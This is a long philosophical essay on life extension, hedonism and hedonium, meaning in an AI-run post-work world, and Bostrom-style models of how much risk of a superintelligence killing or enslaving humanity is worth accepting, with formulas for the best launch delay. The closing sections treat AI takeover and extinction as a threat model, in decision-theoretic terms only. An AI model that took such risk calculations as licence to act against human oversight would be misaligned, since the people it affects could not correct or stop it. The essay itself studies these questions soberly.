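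Someone who wants to delay the treatment can answer that the twin gains no power over her sister by surviving. But rich people who lived for centuries could accumulate wealth and influence, and might then oppose the subsidies that Davis relies on. On this argument, societies should build institutions that can guarantee wide access before they develop the treatment.

Waiting has disadvantages for the poor as well. Suppose that the treatment would reach rich people in 2050 and poor people in 2080. If a society delays it by twenty years and the gap stays the same, poor people get it in 2100. They gain from the delay only if it shortens the gap by more than twenty years. That could happen, but a general distrust of the rich is not enough evidence to expect it. Kuruc and Manley observe that health improvements have historically spread to poor countries faster than income gains, and that ageing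 is especially hard on manual workers. This favours developing the treatment while arguing for subsidies.

### A fair innings

If there were not enough doses for everyone, age might help decide who should get them. On the "fair innings" view, people are entitled to help reaching a certain age, say seventy, but not living beyond it. Harris distinguishes two justifications for this view. One is that seventy years is a fair share of life, and the other is that it is enough for a complete life, with time to grow up, work and see one's children grow. He objects that most people don't think of their lives as having a fixed shape, and that Nelson Mandela was past seventy when he left prison, with much of his work ahead of him.

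Applied to ageing, the view might recommend treatments that wear off after a set time. Harris compares these to a slow poison, but a treatment that wears off at age 200 gives 120 more years to someone who would otherwise have died at 80. The comparison is fairer if doctors could just as easily have given that person a permanent treatment and added the limit on purpose.

The fair span may need to rise as people live longer. Harris suggests that if children were born without the tendency to age, immortality might be the fair innings. Seventy years seems fair partly because it is close to what people now get. According to Public Ethics Radio, average life expectancy worldwide was 31 in 1900, and few people would now call that a fair share. But if the span rose to match the longest lives available, almost everyone would fall short of it, and it would no longer help us decide whom to treat first.

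A better rule is to give priority to whoever has had fewer years, without setting a fixed span. If there is only one dose, it should go to Priya, who is thirty, before Walter, who is ninety, even though the simple sum gives each of them 500 units. A child with malaria comes before both. Once there is enough for Walter too, his age is no reason to refuse him a dose.

### People who never leave

Longer lives could leave the old in control of how the world is run, even if the young had priority in treatment. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, imagines a button that would have made everyone immortal a hundred, a thousand or three thousand years ago, and would not want to press it. Repressive rulers might have kept power for ever, and established thinkers might have suppressed new ideas.

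In reply, a reader quoted an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had modelled how long authoritarian leaders stay in power. They last about twelve years on average, and would last only about four years longer if they did not age, because rivals remove most of them. Kuruc and Manley add that a dictator's natural death is almost never followed by a move to democracy. Cotton-Barratt answers that the extremes matter more than the average. If 98 out of 100 ageless dictators ruled for sixteen years and the other two for a thousand, those two would account for more than half of all the years of dictatorship. We can't rule this out from the records of past dictators, because all of them aged.

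Sandberg is more worried about universities, where professors could hold their posts indefinitely, and he suggests nobody should keep the same job for more than a century. Kuruc and Manley think science would benefit overall, because older researchers are inflexible partly due to their brains ageing, which the treatment would delay, and because the most able researchers would have more than twice as long at their peak.

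Moral and political views may be harder to keep flexible. Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's post pointed to research by Paul Abramson and Ronald Inglehart suggesting that values change largely because new generations replace old ones. The reader also noted that people become set in their views long before their minds decline. Suppose that only people under twenty, and those born later, ever accept some moral reform. After fifty years, those groups will make up about 88% of a stable population in which people live 80 years, but only about 9% of one in which they live 800. People who expected to live with the results of their decisions might think further ahead, but Temkin points out that many people smoke even though they expect to be alive when it harms them.

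Cotton-Barratt would gladly raise life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate to multiply it by a hundred. Temkin doubts that there is a stable stopping point, because once cells can renew themselves, there seems to be no reason why the effect would last forty years rather than a thousand. The mutation model suggests a stopping point, since people would still have neurons they couldn't replace even if the rest of ageing were reversed. If that is right, societies can pursue the first few extra decades of life now, and find out whether measures such as term limits work before anyone lives to three hundred.

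## What would people live for if technology supplied pleasure and did all the work?

Anyone who lives to three hundred may see technology change people's brains so that nobody is ever unhappy, and machines take over all the necessary work. Hedonists should welcome the first change, and they have no reason to regret the second as long as people enjoy their free time. Most rival theories imply that people would also lose something of value with each change.

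### Gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), predicted that biotechnology would abolish suffering in people and animals within about a thousand years. He starts from the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of people's moods to drift back to a personal "set-point" after good or bad luck. Lottery winners and newlyweds, for example, expect lasting happiness but don't get it. Pearce attributes this to natural selection, because discontent often helps animals pass on their genes. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he sides with the young Mill in his crisis, arguing that no improvement in people's surroundings can permanently raise the set-point, so he proposes changing the brain instead.

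Suppose Colin's mood ranges from −5 on his worst days to 5 on his best, and a treatment raises the whole range by 10. His worst days would then feel as good as his best days used to. He would still feel better on some days than others, so a bad tooth could send him to the dentist by making him less blissful. Pearce calls such differences "gradients of bliss". He argues that feelings guide us by changing with our circumstances, and that they could do this without ever becoming unpleasant.

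His favourite evidence comes from a tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s, where doctors gave patients the drug iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which carry signals between brain cells. Pearce proposed increasing the activity of both dopamine, for energy and motivation, and serotonin, for calm and self-control. People would take slow-acting drugs at first, and later generations would inherit the change through edited genes.

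The sanatorium example shows at most that a drug can lift the mood of people who are not depressed. Pearce admits it is harder to show that someone could be blissful for life and still think clearly. An unsigned sequel on his website, HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, concedes that the genetics of suffering is far more complex than people imagined in 1995. It attributes 40% to 50% of the differences in people's well-being to their genes. But thousands of genetic variants contribute, and scores based on the common ones account for only 5% to 10% of the differences, so nobody yet knows which genes to edit. By these figures, at least half of the differences have other causes, so Pearce's pessimism about improving people's surroundings looks exaggerated.

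Most critics have raised ethical objections. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project* lists three: children cannot consent to edited genes, suffering builds character, and governments might force the treatment on people. HedWeb replies to the first that children do not consent to inheriting a tendency to depression either. This is a good answer if the edit is safe, but if it might have harmful side effects, the parents are experimenting on someone who cannot refuse. On the second objection, a hedonist values patience and courage only for the happiness they lead to. Even someone who values these traits for their own sake is unlikely to recommend toothache as a way to develop them.

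Grief is a harder case. Suppose Colin's closest friend dies, and his mood drops from 15 to 5. He still feels as good as he did on the best day of his old life, so we might doubt that he loved his friend. Pearce could answer that a drop of 10 is large, and that Colin can still miss his friend, speak at the funeral and look after the widow. A hedonist will add that painful grief is simply bad for Colin. That seems hasty, because most of us want our friends to miss us. But we don't want them to suffer for years, so we might accept a much milder grief than people now feel.

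### Hedonium

If pleasure is the only good, it is not obvious why Colin's mood should ever drop, since he would have more pleasure if he stayed at 15 all the time. Pearce compares staying at 15 to rats pressing a lever for days to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. He calls it a legitimate choice but does not recommend it. Gradients keep people motivated, and most people want to be happy *about* something. According to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he also stresses that gradients are compatible with many values.

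For a strict hedonist, these reasons hold only while people have to look after themselves. A *Book review* on the site GreaterWrong describes Nick Bostrom's idea of an invisible "exoskin" that would pull your hand off a hot plate without your feeling pain. If machines protected Colin from every danger, his lower moods would no longer be useful, and a strict hedonist would have no reason to keep them.

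Human brains spend much of their energy on walking, remembering and recognising faces, so they are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell, 2019) discusses "hedonium", the hypothetical arrangement of matter that would be best at feeling pleasure. Someone who wants to maximise total pleasure should aim to fill the universe with hedonium, perhaps by sending out robots that copy themselves.

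Trammell adds that each further improvement in an experience may take more resources than the last. Suppose the robots need one year to make a planet half as pleasant as it could be, and ten years to make it perfect. In ten years they could produce one perfect planet, worth 100 units of pleasure, or ten half-perfect ones, worth 500 in total. They should therefore make half-perfect planets until new planets become so hard to reach that improving the old ones is a better use of their time.

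Hedonists don't have to want hedonium. Prudential hedonism gives nobody a reason to create new individuals. The argument for hedonium requires axiological hedonism and the claim that we should produce as much good as possible. On a person-affecting view, hedonium benefits nobody whose interests count in the decision. It would also be terrible for people if the robots took their planet to make it.

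A total hedonist can avoid some of the horror by leaving the Earth alone. If the universe contains billions of lifeless planets, sparing ours would barely reduce the total amount of pleasure. But many people would deny that filling the other planets with hedonium would make the universe much better, because nothing out there would love anyone, know anything or look forward to the next day. The hedonist can reply, as with the oyster, that we are judging an experience we cannot imagine. We might still think that pleasure matters because it is good for someone, and doubt that a lump of hedonium counts as someone.

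This doubt depends partly on what pleasure is. Hedonium would need at least a simple mind if pleasure is an attitude, but it might need less if pleasure is a felt quality. If, as Bramble claims, repeated pleasures add nothing, a single mind feeling the same bliss forever would soon stop gaining anything. That helps hedonists only to a limited extent, because the robots could instead make a trillion short-lived minds, each feeling bliss for the first time.

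### When nobody needs your help

Suppose people reject hedonium and keep human lives, but let machines do the work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that artificial intelligence (AI) goes well and leads to a "post-instrumental" world, where people no longer need to do anything for a practical purpose. In a review also called *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that the book distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. *Shallow redundancy* is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, with schools that prepare children for friendship, conversation, sport, art and the enjoyment of nature.

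*Deep redundancy* would also remove the practical point of most things people do in their free time. People wouldn't need to exercise, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept, or to study, because machines could add knowledge and skills to their brains. Someone who gardens for the vegetables, or reads to her children to teach them to read, would need another reason to do it.

Bostrom is optimistic, mainly because such lives could be rich in other ways, with enormous pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty". In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the book's answer to readers who think mere bliss would be cheating. People could have their minds improved until they appreciated art and science better than any critic or physicist alive today. If they ran out of profound things to appreciate, they could still enjoy a cup of tea, which Bostrom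 suggests may be worth as much on their 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

For people who want to *do* something, Bostrom proposes "artificial purpose", such as games and challenges that machines design to use all of a person's abilities. A machine could carry a climber to the top of Everest, but climbers today can already hire a helicopter and don't think this makes the climb pointless. Similarly, nobody has ever needed Colin to solve his crosswords, because the person who set them already knows the answers.

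Alexander doubts that sport would survive, because a weightlifting contest would be dull if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift. Such predictions would remove the suspense, but many people already run marathons with no chance of winning and a good idea of their finishing time, because they want to have run the distance themselves.

Other goals depend on somebody needing you. In one of Bostrom's schemes, a friend promises to be sad unless you climb Everest, so your climb makes a difference to her. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about would be a more natural version. Bostrom also points out that machines cannot take over everything. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot could not do it for you. The same is true of keeping a promise or being someone's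 old friend. People already live partly for such things, and they could still do so if machines did all the practical work.

### Achievement and appreciation

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps". When a machine does the difficult part of a job, the result may be as good as ever, but no human being has achieved much. A person who presses the button has no more to be proud of than Hugo had after he unplugged Vera's freezer. In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher suggests that people could turn to games, where they value the skill and effort for their own sake. Games can supply difficulty and skill, but Vera's achievement was also great because millions of children needed a vaccine, and games cannot supply that kind of need.

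Metz's theory of meaning raises a related problem. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts that, on this theory, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and that people whose efforts were redundant would fail this test. But redundant efforts can still produce something good. If Priya cooks dinner for her friends, she has produced a good dinner even if a machine could have made a slightly better one. She loses the ability to make the world better than it would have been without her, but on the good cause account, her dinner could still add meaning to her life.

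But Priya could do this only if the machine didn't do the work for her. That is harmless when the task is making dinner, but if Vera insisted on finding a cure herself when a machine could have found it years earlier, children would die for the sake of her achievement. Anyone who loved those children would let the machine do it. In a post-instrumental world, people could therefore produce value on their own only where little was at stake, or where it mattered to someone that a particular person did it.

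Bostrom's deeper answer is that people need not produce value. They can orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and they would have more good things to love, and more time to love them, than anyone has today. He asks why this should not be enough for a meaningful life. Wolf would probably say that it is not quite enough, since she requires people to act on what they love. Appreciation does seem to add some meaning. Someone who understands and loves Haydn's quartets has a more meaningful life than someone who feels equally good in a warm bath. But Haydn's life seems more meaningful than the listener's, and the theory has to allow for that.

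Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and rich experience against lost meaning. We can see what is missing by returning to the formula for Ruth's choice, C = H + λM, where λ is how much happiness a unit of meaning is worth. Suppose that a good life today has 400 units of happiness and 100 of meaning, while one in Bostrom's utopia has 4,000 and 20. The utopian life is better overall if

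4,000 + 20λ > 400 + 100λ,

which is true as long as λ is less than 45. An optimist has to argue that meaning is worth less than that, or that people would lose less of it. Bostrom's account of appreciation is an argument for the latter, but Hammerton also points out that he does not systematically defend it against rival theories.

### People who already live without work

Nobody has lived in a world where technology does all the work, but many people live without jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how they fare. The results depend on whether researchers measure mood, life satisfaction or sense of purpose.

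Losing a job seems to affect everyday mood less than we might expect. In some research, unemployed people report feeling about as good on average as people with jobs, because working is often unpleasant and they spend more of the day on leisure. But their life satisfaction and mental health decline. The damage grows with time out of work, and lost income explains only part of it. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed had a 79% higher death rate that year, and the rate was still 11% higher twenty years later. A hedonist who looked only at average mood would miss much of this suffering.

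Retirees do much better. In large American surveys, over 90% are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found little change in well-being for about 70% of them, a temporary fall for about 25%, and an improvement for the other 5%. It included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which may have made the results look too favorable. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire do worse, much as unemployed people do.

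Retirement is associated with a slightly weaker sense of purpose on average, but people who leave exhausting jobs in which they had little control often feel more purpose afterwards. In a recent American poll, 67% of people said jobs are necessary for purpose and dignity. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) argues instead that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that new sources of meaning would replace it. The findings on retirement suggest that both claims are too general.

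In the review, public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones. The government jobs it covers are secure and well paid, with light workloads. Because this evidence compares two kinds of job, it does not prove what people sometimes claim about the Gulf states, that a rich society can live happily without working. It may show that people can be content with easy work, which is not the same as having a purpose.

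Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from other people's expectations. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In Britain, unemployment hurt people less when their partners or neighbours were also out of work. Shallow redundancy would probably hurt people less than unemployment does now, as long as everyone has enough to live on, because nobody would need to feel ashamed of not having a job if nobody else had one.

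Volunteering helps older people keep a sense of purpose. Even an hour a week makes a difference, though it helps more when they feel appreciated. But a food bank volunteer knows that someone will eat because of her, and in Bostrom's world of deep redundancy everyone would eat anyway, so we can learn less from volunteering about that world. Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, so perhaps people who could stop being useful would often choose not to.

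### Mathematicians in late 2026

Mathematicians are already learning what it is like when machines can do the most admired part of their work. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of computer code. Software has confirmed every line, but nobody yet understands the proof.

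*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Of these, 69.9% said the last couple of months had lowered their chances of staying in academic mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that 77% felt less motivated to do research because of AI and 10% felt more motivated. Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if an AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six said they would be "very happy".

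We can't tell from these figures how much of the gloom is about meaning. The survey spread through colleagues and group chats, so it may have attracted people with the strongest feelings. Some of the gloom may also be about jobs, since 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent one. But some of the comments are about what mathematics is for. One person compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, which you can cross without touching the valley below. Another didn't mind if AI found new results first: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

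If Ruth were starting on her theorem now, she would have to ask which of these people she resembled. If she wanted above all to prove it herself, an AI that proved it first would frustrate the main desire of her life, whatever it added to human knowledge. If she wanted to understand why the theorem was true, the AI might help her. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the whole profession to care less about who proved a result first and more about understanding and explaining it. That would give mathematicians plenty to do as long as there are proofs that nobody understands. In a post-instrumental world, machines would also be better than people at explaining proofs, and people would study mathematics because they loved it.

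### Gains and losses

Vera would lose more than Colin in a world that no longer needed anyone's help. He could still do his crosswords and be kind to his neighbours. She would have no diseases left to cure, but she has good reason to accept that loss, because she wanted the children to be well. Most people today find plenty to live for in one another's company and in things they enjoy doing well, though few do anything as important as Vera's work. The table assumes that everyone is free and well provided for, and that people go on living human lives instead of being replaced by hedonium.

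| Theory | What people would gain | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential hedonism | Far more pleasure and no pain | Nothing |
| Axiological hedonism | The same, for every sentient being | The extra pleasure that hedonium could have felt |
| Desire theory | Nearly everything they want to have or enjoy | The fulfilment of desires to be needed or to make discoveries first |
| Objective list | Knowledge, beauty and time for friends | Achievements that matter outside games |
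| Perfectionism | Greater abilities and the leisure to use them | The exercise of any ability they leave to machines |
| Kagan's hybrid | More enjoyment of worthwhile things | Nothing, unless they settle for bliss about nothing in particular |
| Wolf on meaning | More time for what they love | Many chances to create or protect it |
| Metz on meaning | A better understanding of the fundamental conditions of life | Most chances to improve those conditions |
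| Good cause account | No extra meaning from the good that machines do | The meaning they would have gained by doing that good themselves |
| Bostrom on meaning | More that is worth loving, and a greater capacity to love it | Purposes that depend on practical need |

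## How much risk is a much longer, happier life worth?

The machines that do all the work in Bostrom's utopia might instead kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly do so, and they called for a worldwide ban on building it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease. A patient might sensibly accept a high risk of dying during surgery if success would bring many more years of good health.

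Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so he counts only the interests of people who already exist. How much risk they should accept then depends largely on how much a very long life is worth to them.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching if

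(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version allows for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate m, people live for 1/m years on average, so their remaining years are worth q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one. Launching is better if

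x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Doubling the quality of life after success raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra length has already made success so valuable. If success added just twenty years, the threshold would be 33% at equal quality and 67% at double quality. Under the mutation model of ageing, a thirty-year-old might have 140 years left if a superintelligence could reverse every part of ageing except mutations, which gives a threshold of 71%.

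Readers who commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned two other assumptions. One is that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after success would be 53.6 years and the threshold would fall to 25%. The other is that failure means a quick death. A superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure always meant 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as a year after success would be good, the threshold would be 49%. This possibility should matter to hedonists because they count pain as well as pleasure.

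### How much the extra years count

The 97% figure treats the thousandth extra year as just as valuable as the first. Few people seem to think this way. As Bostrom observes, not many would accept a coin flip that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them immediately. In his more detailed models he therefore gives n years of life the value

u(n) = n^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ = 0.26,

where the curvature γ comes from research in health economics. On this curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. In the simple choice between launching now and never, the threshold becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 93%.

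| How extra years count, at equal quality | Highest acceptable risk | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years left, all counting equally | 97% | Bostrom |
| 1,400 years left, with curvature of 0.26 | 93% | Own |
| 60 years left, all counting equally | 33% | Bostrom |
| 1,400 years left, but years past a normal lifespan add nothing | 0% | Own |

Discounting changes the threshold much more than curvature does. If people care 3% less about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it, a year a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this one, and the threshold drops from 97% to 44%. Anyone who uses the hedonic sum will reject such a discount, because the sum counts an hour of pleasure the same whenever it comes. McMahan's adjustment for psychological connection gives a better reason to discount. If people's concern for their future selves halves every sixty years,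 the discount is about 1.2% a year and the threshold is 66%.

### The full cup

The zero in the table comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better, just as there is no point in pouring more water into a full cup. This view differs from the fair innings view, which concerns who should get help first.

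On this view, a thirty-year-old who would otherwise live to exactly seventy gains nothing from a longer life, so no risk is worth taking for length alone. With the constant death rate in Bostrom's model, however, many thirty-year-olds would die before seventy, and the treatment would help them reach it. That raises the threshold to 36%. A better quality of life can also justify some risk. If everyone would reach seventy anyway but life were twice as good after a successful treatment, the threshold would be 50%.

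Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. Extra years with those troubles may be worth little, but we can't conclude the same about extra years in a young and healthy body, among friends who also live longer. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

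The patients' answers are good evidence for a desire theorist, but a hedonist would want to know how their years felt. Still, it is hard to see how a hedonist could hold that a happy year is worthless because it is someone's seventy-first. Williams and Bramble raised more serious worries, but these suggest that life stops being worth extending at a much later age. If that age were three hundred, a thirty-year-old could still gain up to 230 good years, and the risk threshold would be about 85%. The threshold would change much only if that age were close to the present lifespan.

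### When to launch

Societies could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, so that launching at time t carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate of progress. Life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

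The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and by life expectancy afterwards. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. After that, waiting would lose more through ordinary deaths than it gained in safety. A society that repeated the calculation every year would eventually stop waiting, because p* stays the same while the risk falls towards it. One commenter had feared that such a society would always decide to wait.

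Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, since most of the danger soon disappears. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too slowly to justify any delay. The next table keeps the starting risk at 50% and the annual fall at 10%, and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
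|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Also, curvature of 0.26 | 8.4 years |

Discounting strengthens the case for waiting because it reduces the value of distant centuries while barely changing the value of the next few decades. If life would be better after success, that is a reason to act sooner, since people would rather not put off the improvement.

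Bostrom argues, though without figures, that giving priority to the worst-off would also bring the launch forward. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait. For his own sake, Walter, who will die tomorrow without treatment, should accept almost any risk, while Priya, who has sixty years left, can wait for a safer launch.

How we decide who is worse off matters here. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because the child has lived fewer years so far. That seems right, and it weakens the case for treating Priya before Walter, since each would otherwise die at ninety. Priority should perhaps go to people whose whole lives would be shortest without treatment.

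Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore advises finishing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is ready, then at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% for another year, before progress slows. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after finishing the system, even if the developers could finish it today.

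### What the patient wants

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He objects that Bostrom considers people's hedonic well-being instead of their preferences. He expects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to a thousand, and would think the question was crazy.

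Häggström has no survey to support this, but suppose he is right. Someone who refused any risk above 1% and was thinking only of her own well-being would have to value all the extra centuries about 1/99 as much as her next forty years. Hardly anyone can think healthy centuries are worth so little. She is more likely to be thinking of her children or of human extinction, or to dislike gambling with other people's lives.

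Grandparents may want superintelligence launched later for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want it launched earlier for the sake of their grandparents, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But a wish for humanity to survive gives people of every age a reason to wait, and no opposing wish offsets it. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes but says they belong in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write. He adds that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

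Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar worry that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that it still helps to work out the risks, whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails here because a patient who refuses an operation is not endangered by someone else's, while people who object to the developers' decision could still die from it.

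Another commenter pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Launching would then raise average life expectancy even if it was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the other 4% their 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 96% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thinks killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. The first reply is correct. The second would not excuse developers who knew the risk and launched anyway, because they would be doing more than allowing progress.

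Several commenters asked why Bostrom did not estimate the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. In the comments he gives no probability, but says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that a war or pandemic could still intervene. He does consider what would follow if the death rate from ageing were about to fall by 90%. People could then wait fifty years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying first than they now face in ten. He accepts that if people became safe from both ageing and disaster, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach. Research on ageing is therefore valuable even to people who expect superintelligence to cure it eventually, because it reduces their risk of dying while they wait.

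### Does the model assume hedonism?

Häggström is right that the model leaves out many preferences, but it doesn't assume hedonism. It requires only that each year of life has a quality and that we can add up the years, weighted by quality. That quality could depend on pleasure, friendship, knowledge or how many of a person's desires are fulfilled that year. The hospital study that Bostrom cites measured what patients preferred, not how they felt.

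The model does assume that a person's good divides neatly into years. This excludes some forms of hedonism, such as Bramble's, under which a year of familiar pleasures may add nothing. It also excludes the view that the shape of a life matters, and it leaves out any benefit that comes after death.

The last of these matters most for extinction. Suppose Vera wants children to go on benefiting from her vaccine long after she has died. On a simple desire theory, extinction would be bad for her even if it came the day after her death, so a person-affecting view could give future generations some weight through the desires of people who exist now. On Parfit's Success Theory, extinction would be bad for her only if her desire was partly about her own life, such as a desire to have made a lasting difference. A hedonist who takes a person-affecting view can count only how people alive today feel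 about the future. If they all died painlessly and without warning, the hedonist view could count the pleasures they missed as a loss, but not the disappearance of humanity.

### People who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, the main loss in extinction is the lives that would have followed. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years for that reduction.

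Waiting has dangers of its own, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease might end humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more. We can see why by replacing the yearly death rate in Bostrom's formula with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to

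0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 1%,

compared with 19% on the person-affecting view. Starting from 50%, this takes about 38 years instead of 9.4.

Survival might not be enough either. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025) that even a free and abundant world could fall far short of the best possible one, because on many moral views a single serious mistake would lose most of the value. If so, a delay would also be useful for working out what kind of future to aim at.

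*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* points out that AIs that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. For an axiological hedonist, the value of that civilisation would depend on how the AIs felt. If they felt nothing, the outcome would be as bad as the asteroid. If they enjoyed life more than people would have, this hedonist could count the loss of humanity as an improvement, as in the case of hedonium.

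### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Nobody can be certain which of these theories is correct, and the launch date may depend on it. One method is to multiply the value each theory gives an outcome by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose you are 90% sure of the full cup view and 10% sure that all years count equally, and that the next forty years are worth 40 units on both. A successful launch is then worth

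0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 units,

and you should accept a risk of up to 77%. A view you think is probably false has decided the matter, because so much more is at stake if it is true.

The same reasoning is also an argument against a hasty launch. If a 10% chance that centuries of extra life are valuable can justify a large risk, then even a 1% chance that future generations matter should count heavily against taking that risk, because they could include vastly more people. It would be inconsistent to apply the reasoning to only one of these cases, but someone who applies it to both will end up following the impersonal view almost regardless of how unlikely she thinks it is.

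Bostrom has suggested treating one's moral views as a "moral parliament", and in the comments he describes the person-affecting view as one group within it. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain, so no theory can win merely because it implies higher stakes. The calculations below use Bostrom's formula to show what the delegates might bargain over. The risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the last column includes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

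| Delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive now | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 years | 92% |
| 38 years | 1% | 561 years | 95% |

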